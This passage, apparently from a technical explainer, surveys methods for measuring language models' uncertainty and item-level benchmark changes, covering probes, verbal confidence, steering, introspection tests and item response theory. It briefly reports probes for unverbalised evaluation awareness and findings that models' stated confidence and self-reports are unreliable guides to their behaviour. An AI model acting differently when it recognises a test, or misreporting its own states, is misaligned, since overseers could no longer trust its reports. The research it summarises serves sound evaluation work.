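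Like layer depth, a state measured at the end of the prompt is practically the same for every attempt at an item in the same context. To get a state that varies between attempts and still precedes the condition, an evaluator can let the model write half of its reasoning, measure the state, and then insert the hint into a random half of the continuations.

### Repeated answers and token probabilities

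The simplest measure of uncertainty is the spread of answers when the model attempts an item many times. If a share p of the attempts gives each answer, the *entropy* of the answers is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Twenty identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two answers has 1 bit, and an even split between four has 2. Measuring entropy requires only the model's output, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Free-text answers first need grouping by meaning, and grouping mistakes add to the apparent uncertainty. Entropy is also 0 when a model always gives the same wrong answer.

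With 20 attempts, the estimated share of correct answers has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by running GPT-4o on it 20 times, with the options in a different order each time. The same measure from Google's Gemma 3 27B correlated with GPT-4o's at only 0.44, so one model's scores are a rough substitute for another's.

Token probabilities provide a measure from a single attempt. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. On a multiple-choice item, the evaluator can read the probabilities of the option labels just before the answer. The probability of the chosen option measures confidence, and the entropy of the probabilities across all the options measures uncertainty. Two answers with the same confidence can differ in uncertainty. For example,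 probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 1.36 bits, while 70%, 30%, 0% and 0% have an entropy of 0.88 bits.

These probabilities are often too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues corrected them by dividing all logits by a constant. They chose the constant using separate questions, so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. For GPT-4o it was 4.1. If two options have logits that differ by 8, dividing by 4.1 lowers the probability of the more likely option from 99.97% to 88%.

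To measure token probabilities, the evaluator needs an interface that returns them and a format in which one token determines the answer. These probabilities are less useful after long written reasoning, because the reasoning usually contains the answer already, and the final token's probability is then close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Probes and written reasoning

A *linear probe* looks for a state in the model's activations, the list of numbers r that represents a token at a given layer. The evaluator records r at a fixed point, such as the last token of the question, for many items that already have a label, such as whether the model went on to answer correctly. A regression then finds the weights w and constant b with which

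P(label) = 1/(1 + e^−(w · r + b))

best fits the labels. Items held back from the fit show how well the probe works. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), for instance, used 90% of a set of science questions for fitting and 10% for testing.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its activations after it had read the question but before it produced the first token of its answer. In three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own predictions.

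Probes require access to the model's internals, and they pick up anything that correlates with the label, including the topic of the question. They can also lose accuracy when the model is used differently. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe for success reached an AUC of only 0.64 when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length. A small neural network reading the same activations reached 0.76, so they still contained some information that the linear probe missed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested had a median AUC of 0.66 across four benchmarks.

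If a model reasons in text, a second model can read the reasoning and label each trial, for example as doubtful or confident. This classifier can give different labels to repeated attempts at the same item. It needs the full reasoning, which some companies replace with a summary, and it misses any state that the model doesn't write about. Doubt may also appear because an attempt is already failing. The evaluator should at least hide the final answer and its score from the classifier, and check a sample of the labels by hand.

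### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to measure a model's state is to ask the model to report it. Kumaran and colleagues showed four models their first-round answers and asked them to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two explanations of such reports. They could be a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer, or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

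In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even when the analysis already included the other. If both measures are normally distributed and an evaluator splits each at its median, a correlation of 0.35 means that about 61% of trials fall in the same half on both measures, compared with 50% by chance. Which trials count as unsure therefore depends largely on the measure the evaluator chooses.

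### Does confidence drive abstention?

A state that influences the model's behaviour is a more useful splitting variable than one that only correlates with it. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence influences abstention. They measured GPT-4o's token-based confidence in a first round with no option to abstain, so that option can't have affected the scores. When confidence was 10 points higher, the model's chance of abstaining in the second round was about 12 points lower. Difficulty and the availability of relevant Wikipedia text predicted abstention much less well.

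In a later round, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention correlated at 0.63 with the threshold and at −0.69 with first-round confidence. When they instead used confidence measured after the instruction, the correlations were 0.11 and −0.91. Someone who had only the later measurement might conclude that the threshold hardly mattered, although it had already influenced those confidence scores.

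To test causation, the researchers used *activation steering*, which changes a model's activations directly. They chose 50 trials that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 in which the best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and 25 in which the two were close. They then subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding the resulting vector to Gemma's activations should raise its confidence, and subtracting the vector should lower it. On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest subtraction and 7.0% with the strongest addition. Accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%, as it attempted more questions.

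A *mediation analysis* then estimated how much of steering's effect on abstention came through changes in confidence. The intermediate variable, representing confidence, was the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The analysis multiplied steering's effect on this variable by the variable's effect on abstention, then compared the product with steering's total effect. In log-odds, the product was −0.55 and the total effect was −0.82, so changes in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the total. Changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for another 26.2%.

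Question difficulty could inflate the first share if steering had a larger effect on easy questions and the model also abstained less often on them. The share was 71.0% when Kumaran and colleagues added GPT-4o's difficulty scores to the analysis, and 70.5% when they used Gemma's own scores.

This control doesn't address another weakness in the analysis, which is that the intermediate variable is almost the outcome itself. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The intermediate variable is the change in the difference between those two probabilities. It would therefore probably account for a large share of steering's effect whether steering acted on confidence or directly on the inclination to pick the fifth option. The steering vector also came from the same contrast. The experiment shows that this direction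 in the network controls abstention, but the evidence that the direction represents confidence comes more from the first-round measurements.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models often fail to act on the confidence they state. They offered models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 or more, but only 26% of its decisions followed the rule. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

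These models had to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas Kumaran and colleagues either stated the threshold or told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Wording also affected abstention in their study. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model was confident just because it answered.

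### What a numeric rating measures

Researchers can check stated confidence against accuracy, but a rating of a state such as wellbeing has no such external standard. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared models' ratings from 0 to 9 with linear probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each of eight open models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, held 100 ten-turn conversations. The researchers asked for ratings at every turn in a separate copy of the conversation, so the questions didn't affect later turns.

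They read the probes over the model's last response before the question, and again just before the model gave its rating. Among the combinations of model and state with a significant positive association, the earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings and the later one 13.6%. Asking the question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading after the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last response moved it just as far.

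The ratings also didn't clearly distinguish between states. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in 9 of 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. Steering the model along a probe's direction shifted the rating as expected in 25 of the 32, so the ratings depend on these activations to some extent. Larger models' ratings were no better at tracking the state before the question. The later probe reading may partly reflect the number the model is about to write, since both come from the same computation.

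Asking for the rating in a separate copy keeps the question from affecting the trial, but it doesn't make the rating a good measure of the model's state before the question.

### Reports of injected concepts

Anthropic researchers tested self-reports against states they had created. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), they recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. They added the resulting vector to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model succeeded if it reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did so on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, Anthropic's production models reported none in 100 trials.

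*Introspection or entropy?*, a critique based on experiments with 14 open models, offers a simpler explanation. Adding a vector disturbs the network and makes its yes-or-no answers less certain. If "no" was almost certain before, "yes" becomes more likely, whether the question is about injected thoughts or about whether the Earth is flat. The vector is still active while the model generates the rest of its answer, so after a "yes" the model is likely to name the injected concept.

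Anthropic had injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. According to the critique, counting answers can miss a shift in the logits. If the logit for "yes" is 10 below the logit for "no", raising it by 4 changes the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.25%. If it starts 2 below, the same rise changes the probability from 12% to 88%. On average, injection shifted the "yes" logit relative to the "no" logit about as much on the detection question as on the factual ones, with a difference of 0.01 and a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. That average hides large differences in opposite directions, including +4.1 for one Qwen model and −2.8 for another.

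The critique's second test paired a question about one concept, such as oceans, with an injection of either that concept or an unrelated one, such as masquerades. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched.

The critique didn't test Claude, and its explanation of how models name the concept depends on the vector staying active. *Latent Introspection* (2026) applied the vector only to an earlier turn of the conversation and still found signs of detection in Qwen-32B. Researchers agree more widely that models' reports of what was injected are unreliable. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and that they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

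*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, with nothing injected. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, so their reports may only indicate that something is unusual. The researchers also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. An evaluator who splits items by such self-reports could therefore be splitting them by content, which can be done without the self-reports.

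### What labelling errors do to a difference

Every measure misclassifies some trials. Its *sensitivity* is the share of in-state trials that it flags (a different quantity from d′), and its *specificity* is the share of other trials it leaves unflagged. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged trials that are in the state, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of unflagged trials that are not.

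Let p₁ be the success rate in the state and p₀ the rate outside it. If, within each of these groups, labelling errors are unrelated to success, the flagged trials succeed at a rate of PPV × p₁ + (1 − PPV) × p₀, and the unflagged ones at (1 − NPV) × p₁ + NPV × p₀. Subtracting gives

observed difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true difference

Suppose 100 of 1,000 trials are in the state, and the measure has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly flags 80 trials and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 80/170, or 47%. Of the 830 unflagged trials, 810 are not in the state, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 98%. The measured difference between flagged and unflagged trials is the true difference multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1, which is 0.447 here, so a true difference of 30 points appears as about 13. Interactions shrink by the same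 factor if the errors are equally common under both conditions.

| Trials in the state | Sensitivity | Specificity | How 30 points appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 21 |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 13 |
| 2% | 80% | 90% | 4 |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 16 |
| 10% | 80% | 99% | 26 |

When a state is rare, false alarms distort the measured effect more than missed cases do, because they come from a much larger group. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.66, and its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in trials with and without the state. If it wrongly flags 10% of the trials without the state, it catches only about 24% of the trials with it. If the state occurs in 10% of trials, a true difference of 30 points between trials with and without it then appears as a difference of about 4 points between flagged and unflagged trials.

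Claude's self-reports caught only 20% of injected concepts. A self-report with that detection rate would still measure a true 30-point difference as 28 points if it never gave a false alarm. But zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3%, which would reduce the measured difference to 10 points. Either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate could also be worse for a state that arises naturally, such as doubt.

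If a hand-labelled sample provides the PPV and NPV, the evaluator can estimate the true difference by dividing the observed difference by the factor. Dividing by a factor of 0.447 also makes the standard error 2.2 times as large.

The formula fails when labelling errors depend on the outcome. Suppose the model succeeds on 60% of trials whether it is unsure or not, but a classifier labels 10% of the successful trials and 30% of the failed ones as unsure. Out of 100 trials, it labels 6 successes and 12 failures as unsure. The success rate is then 33% among the trials labelled unsure and 66% among the rest, although the true difference is zero.

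## What happens to individual questions when a benchmark score barely moves?

An evaluator can find effects that an average hides by comparing two versions of a model item by item, without measuring any model state. AI companies retire old models on published schedules, so anyone who has built software on one must eventually move to its successor, often after checking only that benchmark scores have not dropped. The conditional effect of the update on each item is the change in the model's probability of passing it, and estimating that change requires repeated trials under both versions.

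### Fifty attempts per item

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model attempted each of 900 items 50 times, for 135,000 trials in total. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 prompts from IFBench with instructions that a program can check. All request settings except the model name stayed the same.

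An item counted as reliably improved or regressed if its observed pass rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant on Fisher's exact test after a correction for testing many items at once. The test computes how often chance alone would divide the successes so unevenly between two models. An item counted as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero. The rest were inconclusive.

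| Update | Benchmark | Score change (points) | Items improved | Items regressed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
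| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Every row contains both improved and regressed items. In the row with the largest score gain, 7.3 points, 6 of 100 problems regressed. Among the rows where the score rose, IFBench had the highest share of regressed items, at 8.3%. Its average rose by 1.9 points, with 34 prompts improving and 25 regressing.

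Results on some problems changed in one update and changed back in the next. On Omni-MATH hard, results changed reliably on 23 problems from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on 24 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but a team that went straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol would have seen only 15 change.

Changes smaller than 20 points mostly went undetected. Lowering the threshold from 20 points to 10 raised the share of changed SuperGPQA items in the first update only from 13.2% to 13.6%, because 50 attempts per model are seldom enough to establish such small changes. A single attempt per model is much less reliable for detecting changes. When Xu and Wu drew one attempt at random for each item and model, 207 of the 457 reliable changes in the table appeared as a flip in the right direction, 18 appeared as a flip in the wrong direction and 232 did not appear. Of the 396 flips in these single attempts, 51 were on items classified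 as practically equivalent using the full data.

An update can also increase token use much more in a few trials than in most. On IFBench, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, while the 95th percentile rose by 68%. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said after the launch that his team had focused on average and median usage and had missed cases of much heavier use.

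### Strict and loose scoring

The strict IFBench score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol, from 64.6% to 60.7%, but almost all of this loss depends on how the checker treats formatting. The benchmark's official checker also has a loose mode, which repeats each check after a fixed set of changes to the reply's surface formatting, so that a stray formatting mark doesn't necessarily cause a failure. In this mode, the score fell by only 0.04 points and stayed at about 69.7%. The share of replies that passed only in loose mode rose from 5.1% to 9.0%.

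The drop in the strict score matters to a program that parses the replies, because a reply in the wrong format is as useless to it as a wrong answer. A person reading the replies might not notice the drop. But the loose score is also an average, so its 0.04-point change could hide improvements and regressions that cancel out. Xu and Wu classified items under strict scoring, so their classification does not show whether this happened.

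### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed during therapy or whether two test scores differ only through measurement error. Here an item takes the place of the patient, and its success rates under the old and new versions, p₁ and p₂, take the place of the scores before and after therapy. The *Reliable Change Index* (RCI) is

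RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S_diff

S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of the success rates across items. The reliability r measures how well the results repeat. To estimate it, Cacioli randomly split each item's ten attempts into two halves, correlated the items' scores in the two halves, and corrected the correlation for each half having only five attempts. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the part of the spread that comes from noise. An RCI above 1.96 counts as reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as reliable deterioration.

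Four small open models each answered 2,000 multiple-choice items from MMLU-Pro ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with 500 items each from physics, law, psychology and economics. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (both 8 billion parameters), the score rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the items improved reliably and 10.3% deteriorated. From Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) to Qwen 3 (8 billion), the score rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% improved and 12.7% deteriorated. Cacioli calls the total share of changed items *churn*, which was 21% for Llama and 28% for Qwen. The two pairs mostly changed on different items, as the correlation between their RCI values was only 0.11.

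The index uses one S_diff for all items, which makes it too lenient for items of medium difficulty. For Llama, S_diff was 0.085, so a change of 0.167 counted as reliable, which in practice meant two answers out of ten. But an item with a constant 50% pass probability will differ by two or more answers between two sets of ten attempts about half the time. The true standard error of the difference for such an item is √(2 × 0.25/10) = 0.22. S_diff is much smaller because it averages over many items that the models always or never solve, which have almost no noise. Cacioli reports that using a separate value for each level of difficulty classified even more changes as reliable, and concludes that the single value is conservative, but the calculation above suggests the opposite for items near 50%.

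Many of the changes are nevertheless too large to be noise. Half of Llama's 426 changed items gained or lost at least five correct answers out of ten, and half of Qwen's 560 gained or lost at least about nine. If all 952 Llama items on which Cacioli considered change detectable had a constant 50% chance of being answered correctly, only about 40 would differ by five or more.

Cacioli also compared the RCI with single-shot scoring of the Llama pair at temperature zero. Of the 425 items that had changed reliably according to the RCI, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single attempts. Of the 329 items that flipped in the single attempts, 83 (25%) had not changed reliably. The abstract mistakenly describes this 25% as a share of unchanged items. About 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged items flipped. These error rates are calculated as if the RCI were always correct, but it also has errors.

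The paper recommends at least three attempts per item as an inexpensive alternative to single-shot scoring, and reports that this gives a reliability of 0.90. High reliability is easy to reach when items range from always wrong to always right, and it does not mean that three attempts can establish a change on any one item. Even if the old version failed all three times and the new one succeeded all three times, Fisher's test would give a 10% probability of a split at least that uneven if the versions did not differ.

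### What the two permutation nulls test

Both studies compared their counts with a *permutation null*, the results that appear when the version labels are shuffled at random, but they shuffled different things. Suppose the old version solves an item in 9 of 10 attempts and the new one in 1 of 10.

Xu and Wu's method pools the individual outcomes, here ten successes and ten failures, and randomly reassigns ten to each version. Each version usually gets about five successes, and a gap of eight or more occurs about once in 900 reassignments. Repeating this for every item shows how many reliable changes the procedure would report if no pass probability had changed. In each of the nine rows, the 95th percentile of that number was zero. The correction for multiple tests nearly guarantees this, because it limits the chance of even one false alarm to about 5% when nothing has changed. This check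 therefore confirms that the procedure works as designed, but not that every flagged item is genuine, since the correction allows about one in twenty flagged items to be false.

Cacioli shuffled whole blocks of attempts, and the reported limits fit a procedure that swaps all ten outcomes of one version with all ten of the other. In the example, a swap turns a fall from 9 to 1 into a rise from 1 to 9, so the item still counts as reliably changed, but in the opposite direction. For Qwen, the total number of reliably changed items therefore stays at 560 in every shuffle, with an average of 280 in each direction. If 560 coin tosses decide the directions, the 95th percentile for either direction is about 299, which is the limit Cacioli gives.

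Qwen had 306 improvements, above the limit of 299, and 254 deteriorations. The two numbers must add up to 560, so they could not both exceed the limit. The deterioration count falling below it means only that deteriorations did not outnumber improvements, and isn't evidence that those items deteriorated by chance. In effect, comparing against this null tests whether more items improved than deteriorated, which is close to what the aggregate score already measures.

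For Llama, Cacioli reports that improvements and deteriorations both exceeded their limit of 229. By the same reasoning, that limit applies to a total of 426 changed items, which matches the 21% churn. But the counts compared with it, 321 and 270, add up to 591. The full-benchmark percentages correspond to about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, and neither exceeds 229.

### Which items can change at all

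An item that both versions always solve, or never solve, gives no information about small changes in ability. Such *floor* and *ceiling* items made up 52% of the benchmark for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair. Among the remaining Qwen items, 86% changed reliably, so churn is 86% if the evaluator counts only those items and 28% if the evaluator counts the whole benchmark.

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many variable items, meaning items that at least one of their three models solved between 10% and 90% of the time. They tried 30 items from each of eleven benchmarks, with ten attempts per model, and in each category took the benchmark with the highest share of variable items. These were SuperGPQA (43%), Omni-MATH hard (70%) and IFBench (57%). GPQA Diamond had 27% and MMLU-Pro only 7%. The churn of 12% to 24% that Xu and Wu found therefore cannot be carried over to benchmarks in general.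 The share of variable items also depends on the models tested. Cacioli found churn of 21% and 28% on MMLU-Pro with small models that solved fewer than half of its items, whereas few of its items could still vary for the GPT models.

Cacioli's models were also quantised (their weights were rounded to save memory), and he did not test whether this affects the stability of individual items. Xu and Wu's study avoids that limitation, but it covers only one company's models. Xu and Wu also queried the models one after another over two weeks, so a change in the service during that time would look like a difference between versions.

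In Cacioli's data, weak items tended to improve and strong ones to decline. Of the 454 Llama items with a success rate of 20% or less under the old version, 163 improved reliably and none deteriorated. Of the 187 with 80% or more, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Items near zero have little room to fall, and some of the pattern is regression to the mean, in which extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. Cacioli argues that this can't explain the whole pattern, because Llama declined in physics and Qwen in law, and a purely statistical effect should not affect different subjects in different models. This supports some real change by subject, but the association between subject and type of change was weak in both model pairs.

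### Equal scores, different errors

Unrelated models with similar scores can differ on even more items. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that pairs of models with comparable accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of MMLU-Pro items, and to between 16% and 38% when the models scored above 60%. These figures include items that both models got wrong with different answers. If two models each solved 70% of the items and their errors were independent, exactly one would be right on 42% of items (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The best models thus share more errors than independent models would, although far from all of them.

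Yang and Wang attribute the disagreement to systematic differences because the models used fixed prompts and no random sampling. However, one answer per item can't distinguish a large difference in pass probability from a small one that changes the answer.

When researchers use a model's answers as data, it matters which items the model gets wrong. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. The effect size was 0.44 with human grades and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' grades. The model whose grades correlated best with the human ones did not come closest to the original effect. A simulation shows why. Two annotators, each about 94% accurate, label whether patients had an adverse reaction to a drug. One misses reactions mainly among treated patients, and the other mainly among untreated ones. The drug's true effect is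 1.0 in log-odds, but the first annotator's labels give 0.37 and the second's give 1.43. A third annotator, who is only 85% accurate but makes purely random errors, gives 0.62, which is closer to the true effect than either.

### Item response theory

Scores are most commonly broken down by subject, which does reveal some differences. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, models with similar overall scores differed by a median of 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points in the average subject, though chance contributes more to the second figure because each subject has fewer items. A subject score is also an average, so it can hide differences on individual questions. GPT-5.4 and Sol averaged 62.8% and 62.9% on the 180 science items in Xu and Wu's SuperGPQA sample, but they may not have solved the same items. The law score rose by 18 points, but the sample had only six law items.

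*Item response theory*, which specialists in educational testing developed for exams, replaces the subject with an expectation for each item. It describes a model by a single ability θ and an item by up to three numbers:

one parameter: P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

two parameters: P = 1/(1 + e^−a(θ − b))

three parameters: P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−a(θ − b))

P is the probability that the model solves the item, and b is the item's difficulty. In the first two versions, a model whose ability θ equals b has a 50% chance. The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance of success by guessing. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item with b = 0, a = 1 and c = 0. The chance is 88% if a is 2 instead, or 80% if only c changes, to 0.25. An algorithm estimates the models' abilities and the items' parameters together from a table of which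 models solved which items.

In all three versions, a model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of solving each item, so an update can only raise or lower the predicted chances for all items together. Xu and Wu point this out about an earlier study of 18 GPT models that used such a method. Item response theory in this form cannot represent an update in which 34 prompts improve while 25 regress. It can still provide a baseline for how often a model of a given ability should solve a given item, and departures from that baseline are informative.

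### Differential item functioning

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if two groups of models with the same overall ability have different chances of solving it. Suppose two families of 100 models each attempt one item:

| | Weaker models | Stronger models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 40 of 80 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 58 of 100 |
| Family B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 54 of 80 (68%) | 58 of 100 |

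Both families score 58% on the item, so even a breakdown into single items shows no difference. At equal ability, family A is ahead by 30 points among the weaker models and by about 22 among the stronger ones. Family B catches up only because most of its models are strong. The *Mantel–Haenszel* method combines the ability levels into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(A right × B wrong / N) / Σ(A wrong × B right / N)

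N is the number of models at each level. In the example, the numerator is 40 × 16/100 + 18 × 26/100 = 11.08 and the denominator is 40 × 4/100 + 2 × 54/100 = 2.68. The odds ratio is therefore 4.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied this method to the records of 1,000 open models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They sorted the models into ten ability levels and compared three families with the Llama family. Moderate or large DIF appeared in 43% of items for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. They also estimated each model's ability in science and mathematics separately from its ability in all other subjects, and the two correlated at 0.965. A model's strength in one area therefore predicts its strength in the other very well, even though many individual items favour one family over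 another of equal ability.

These percentages call for some caution because the ability scores used to match the models come from the same items, so widespread DIF also distorts the matching. Paquin and Jain repeated the analysis with only the 4,714 items that had shown negligible DIF in every comparison, and again found more DIF in science and mathematics than elsewhere. The 1,000 models also include many variants of each other and cover only 50 combinations of base family and size, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated models would.

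DIF alone does not show why an item favours a group. The cause could be a real difference in skill, a question that leaked into one model family's training data, or the wording. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) treats DIF as evidence that an item measures something other than what it should. It examines HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Closed models pass 78% of its items on average and open-weight models pass 51%. This gap is not DIF, because the groups may differ in ability and DIF is a difference that remains between models of equal ability.

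The two groups can also be two versions of a test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) studied 102 models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Difficulty rankings were similar in English and Spanish (a correlation of 0.67) but much less so in French and Telugu (0.19). To separate shifts in individual problems from a language's overall difficulty, Dhar and colleagues aligned the scales on the quarter of problems whose ranks varied least, then tested the others for remaining shifts. They trace the instability to particular problems. Some kept almost the same rank in every language, while others moved across nearly the whole range. Translation had changed what it takes to solve some of the problems, which each language's average score does not show.

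### A map of models and items

DIF analysis requires groups that the evaluator has named in advance. The *latent space item response model* (LSIRM) looks for patterns without them. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* applies it to results from BBH. It gives every model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them from the log-odds of success:

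log-odds of success = θ + β − distance

Here β is the item's easiness. If θ + β is 2, a model at distance 1 from the item has a 73% chance of success and one at distance 3 has a 27% chance. Two models with the same θ can be good at different items, which ordinary item response theory rules out. The algorithm places models and items so that the distances best explain which models solved which items.

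The two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers had different results on 2,158 of the 5,761 items. One model was right and the other wrong on 1,086 of these, and the reverse was true on the other 1,072. On the map, items from the same task often form separate clusters according to their correct answer. For example, in a task about following directions, the 145 items with the answer "No" lie apart from the 105 with the answer "Yes".

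The Web of Lies task shows what such a cluster can mean. One model was right on all 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and on none of the 128 whose answer is "No". Another had the opposite result on every item. Their scores on the task were 49% and 51%, so a breakdown by task would make them look nearly identical. In signal detection theory, two observers with no sensitivity and opposite extreme biases would produce this pattern. The records contain only whether each answer was right, so they don't prove that either model always gave the same reply.

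The clusters depend partly on scoring. In a separate test of 18 models, items grouped more strongly by correct answer when the evaluator compared the probabilities of option labels such as "A" and "B" rather than the full text of the options. Subtracting the estimated effect of the correct answer from the label-based scores moved the models' ranking further from the one based on option text. With one very weak model excluded, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.88. The adjustment identifies a difference between models, but an evaluator has no reason to treat the adjusted scores as better measures of ability.

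The map also captures information beyond each item's task and correct answer. Adding it to a model that already had an effect for each combination of task and correct answer improved predictions of held-out results in all ten tests. The map's positions have no labels, so an evaluator still has to inspect the items in a cluster to find out what they have in common.

### A single number for evenness

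The measure of evenness in *The Flaw of Averages* is called HARMONY, and by default it does not use a benchmark's official subjects. The method puts two items in the same group if the model's predicted probabilities for them are similar, so the groups can cut across subjects and differ between models. If group i contains a share wᵢ of the items and the model's accuracy there is aᵢ, then

μ = Σ wᵢaᵢ

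Kᵢ = e^−((aᵢ − μ)/s)²

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

where k is the number of groups and s is a typical spread of the accuracies, with a minimum of 2 points. Kᵢ is close to 1 for a group near the average and close to 0 for one far from it. The last line is the entropy of the resulting weights, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Four groups of equal size with 70% accuracy each give a HARMONY of 1. If three groups have 80% and one has 40%, the last group's weight falls to practically zero and HARMONY is log 3/log 4 = 0.79.

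HARMONY can detect unevenness that does not follow a benchmark's official subjects, and it allows comparisons between benchmarks with different subject lists. During the training of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily, while accuracy changed only slightly.

However, the formula is not very sensitive to the size of the differences between groups. In the example with three groups at 80%, HARMONY is 0.79 whether the fourth scores 40% or 70%, because the spread s adapts to the typical group and both scores count as far from the average. With two groups of equal size, HARMONY is always 1, a perfect value, even if the model solves everything in one group and nothing in the other, because both are equally far from the mean. The paper recommends using HARMONY alongside the individual group scores, and only those scores would reveal the problem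 in such a case.

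## Does performance depend on context when the average does not?

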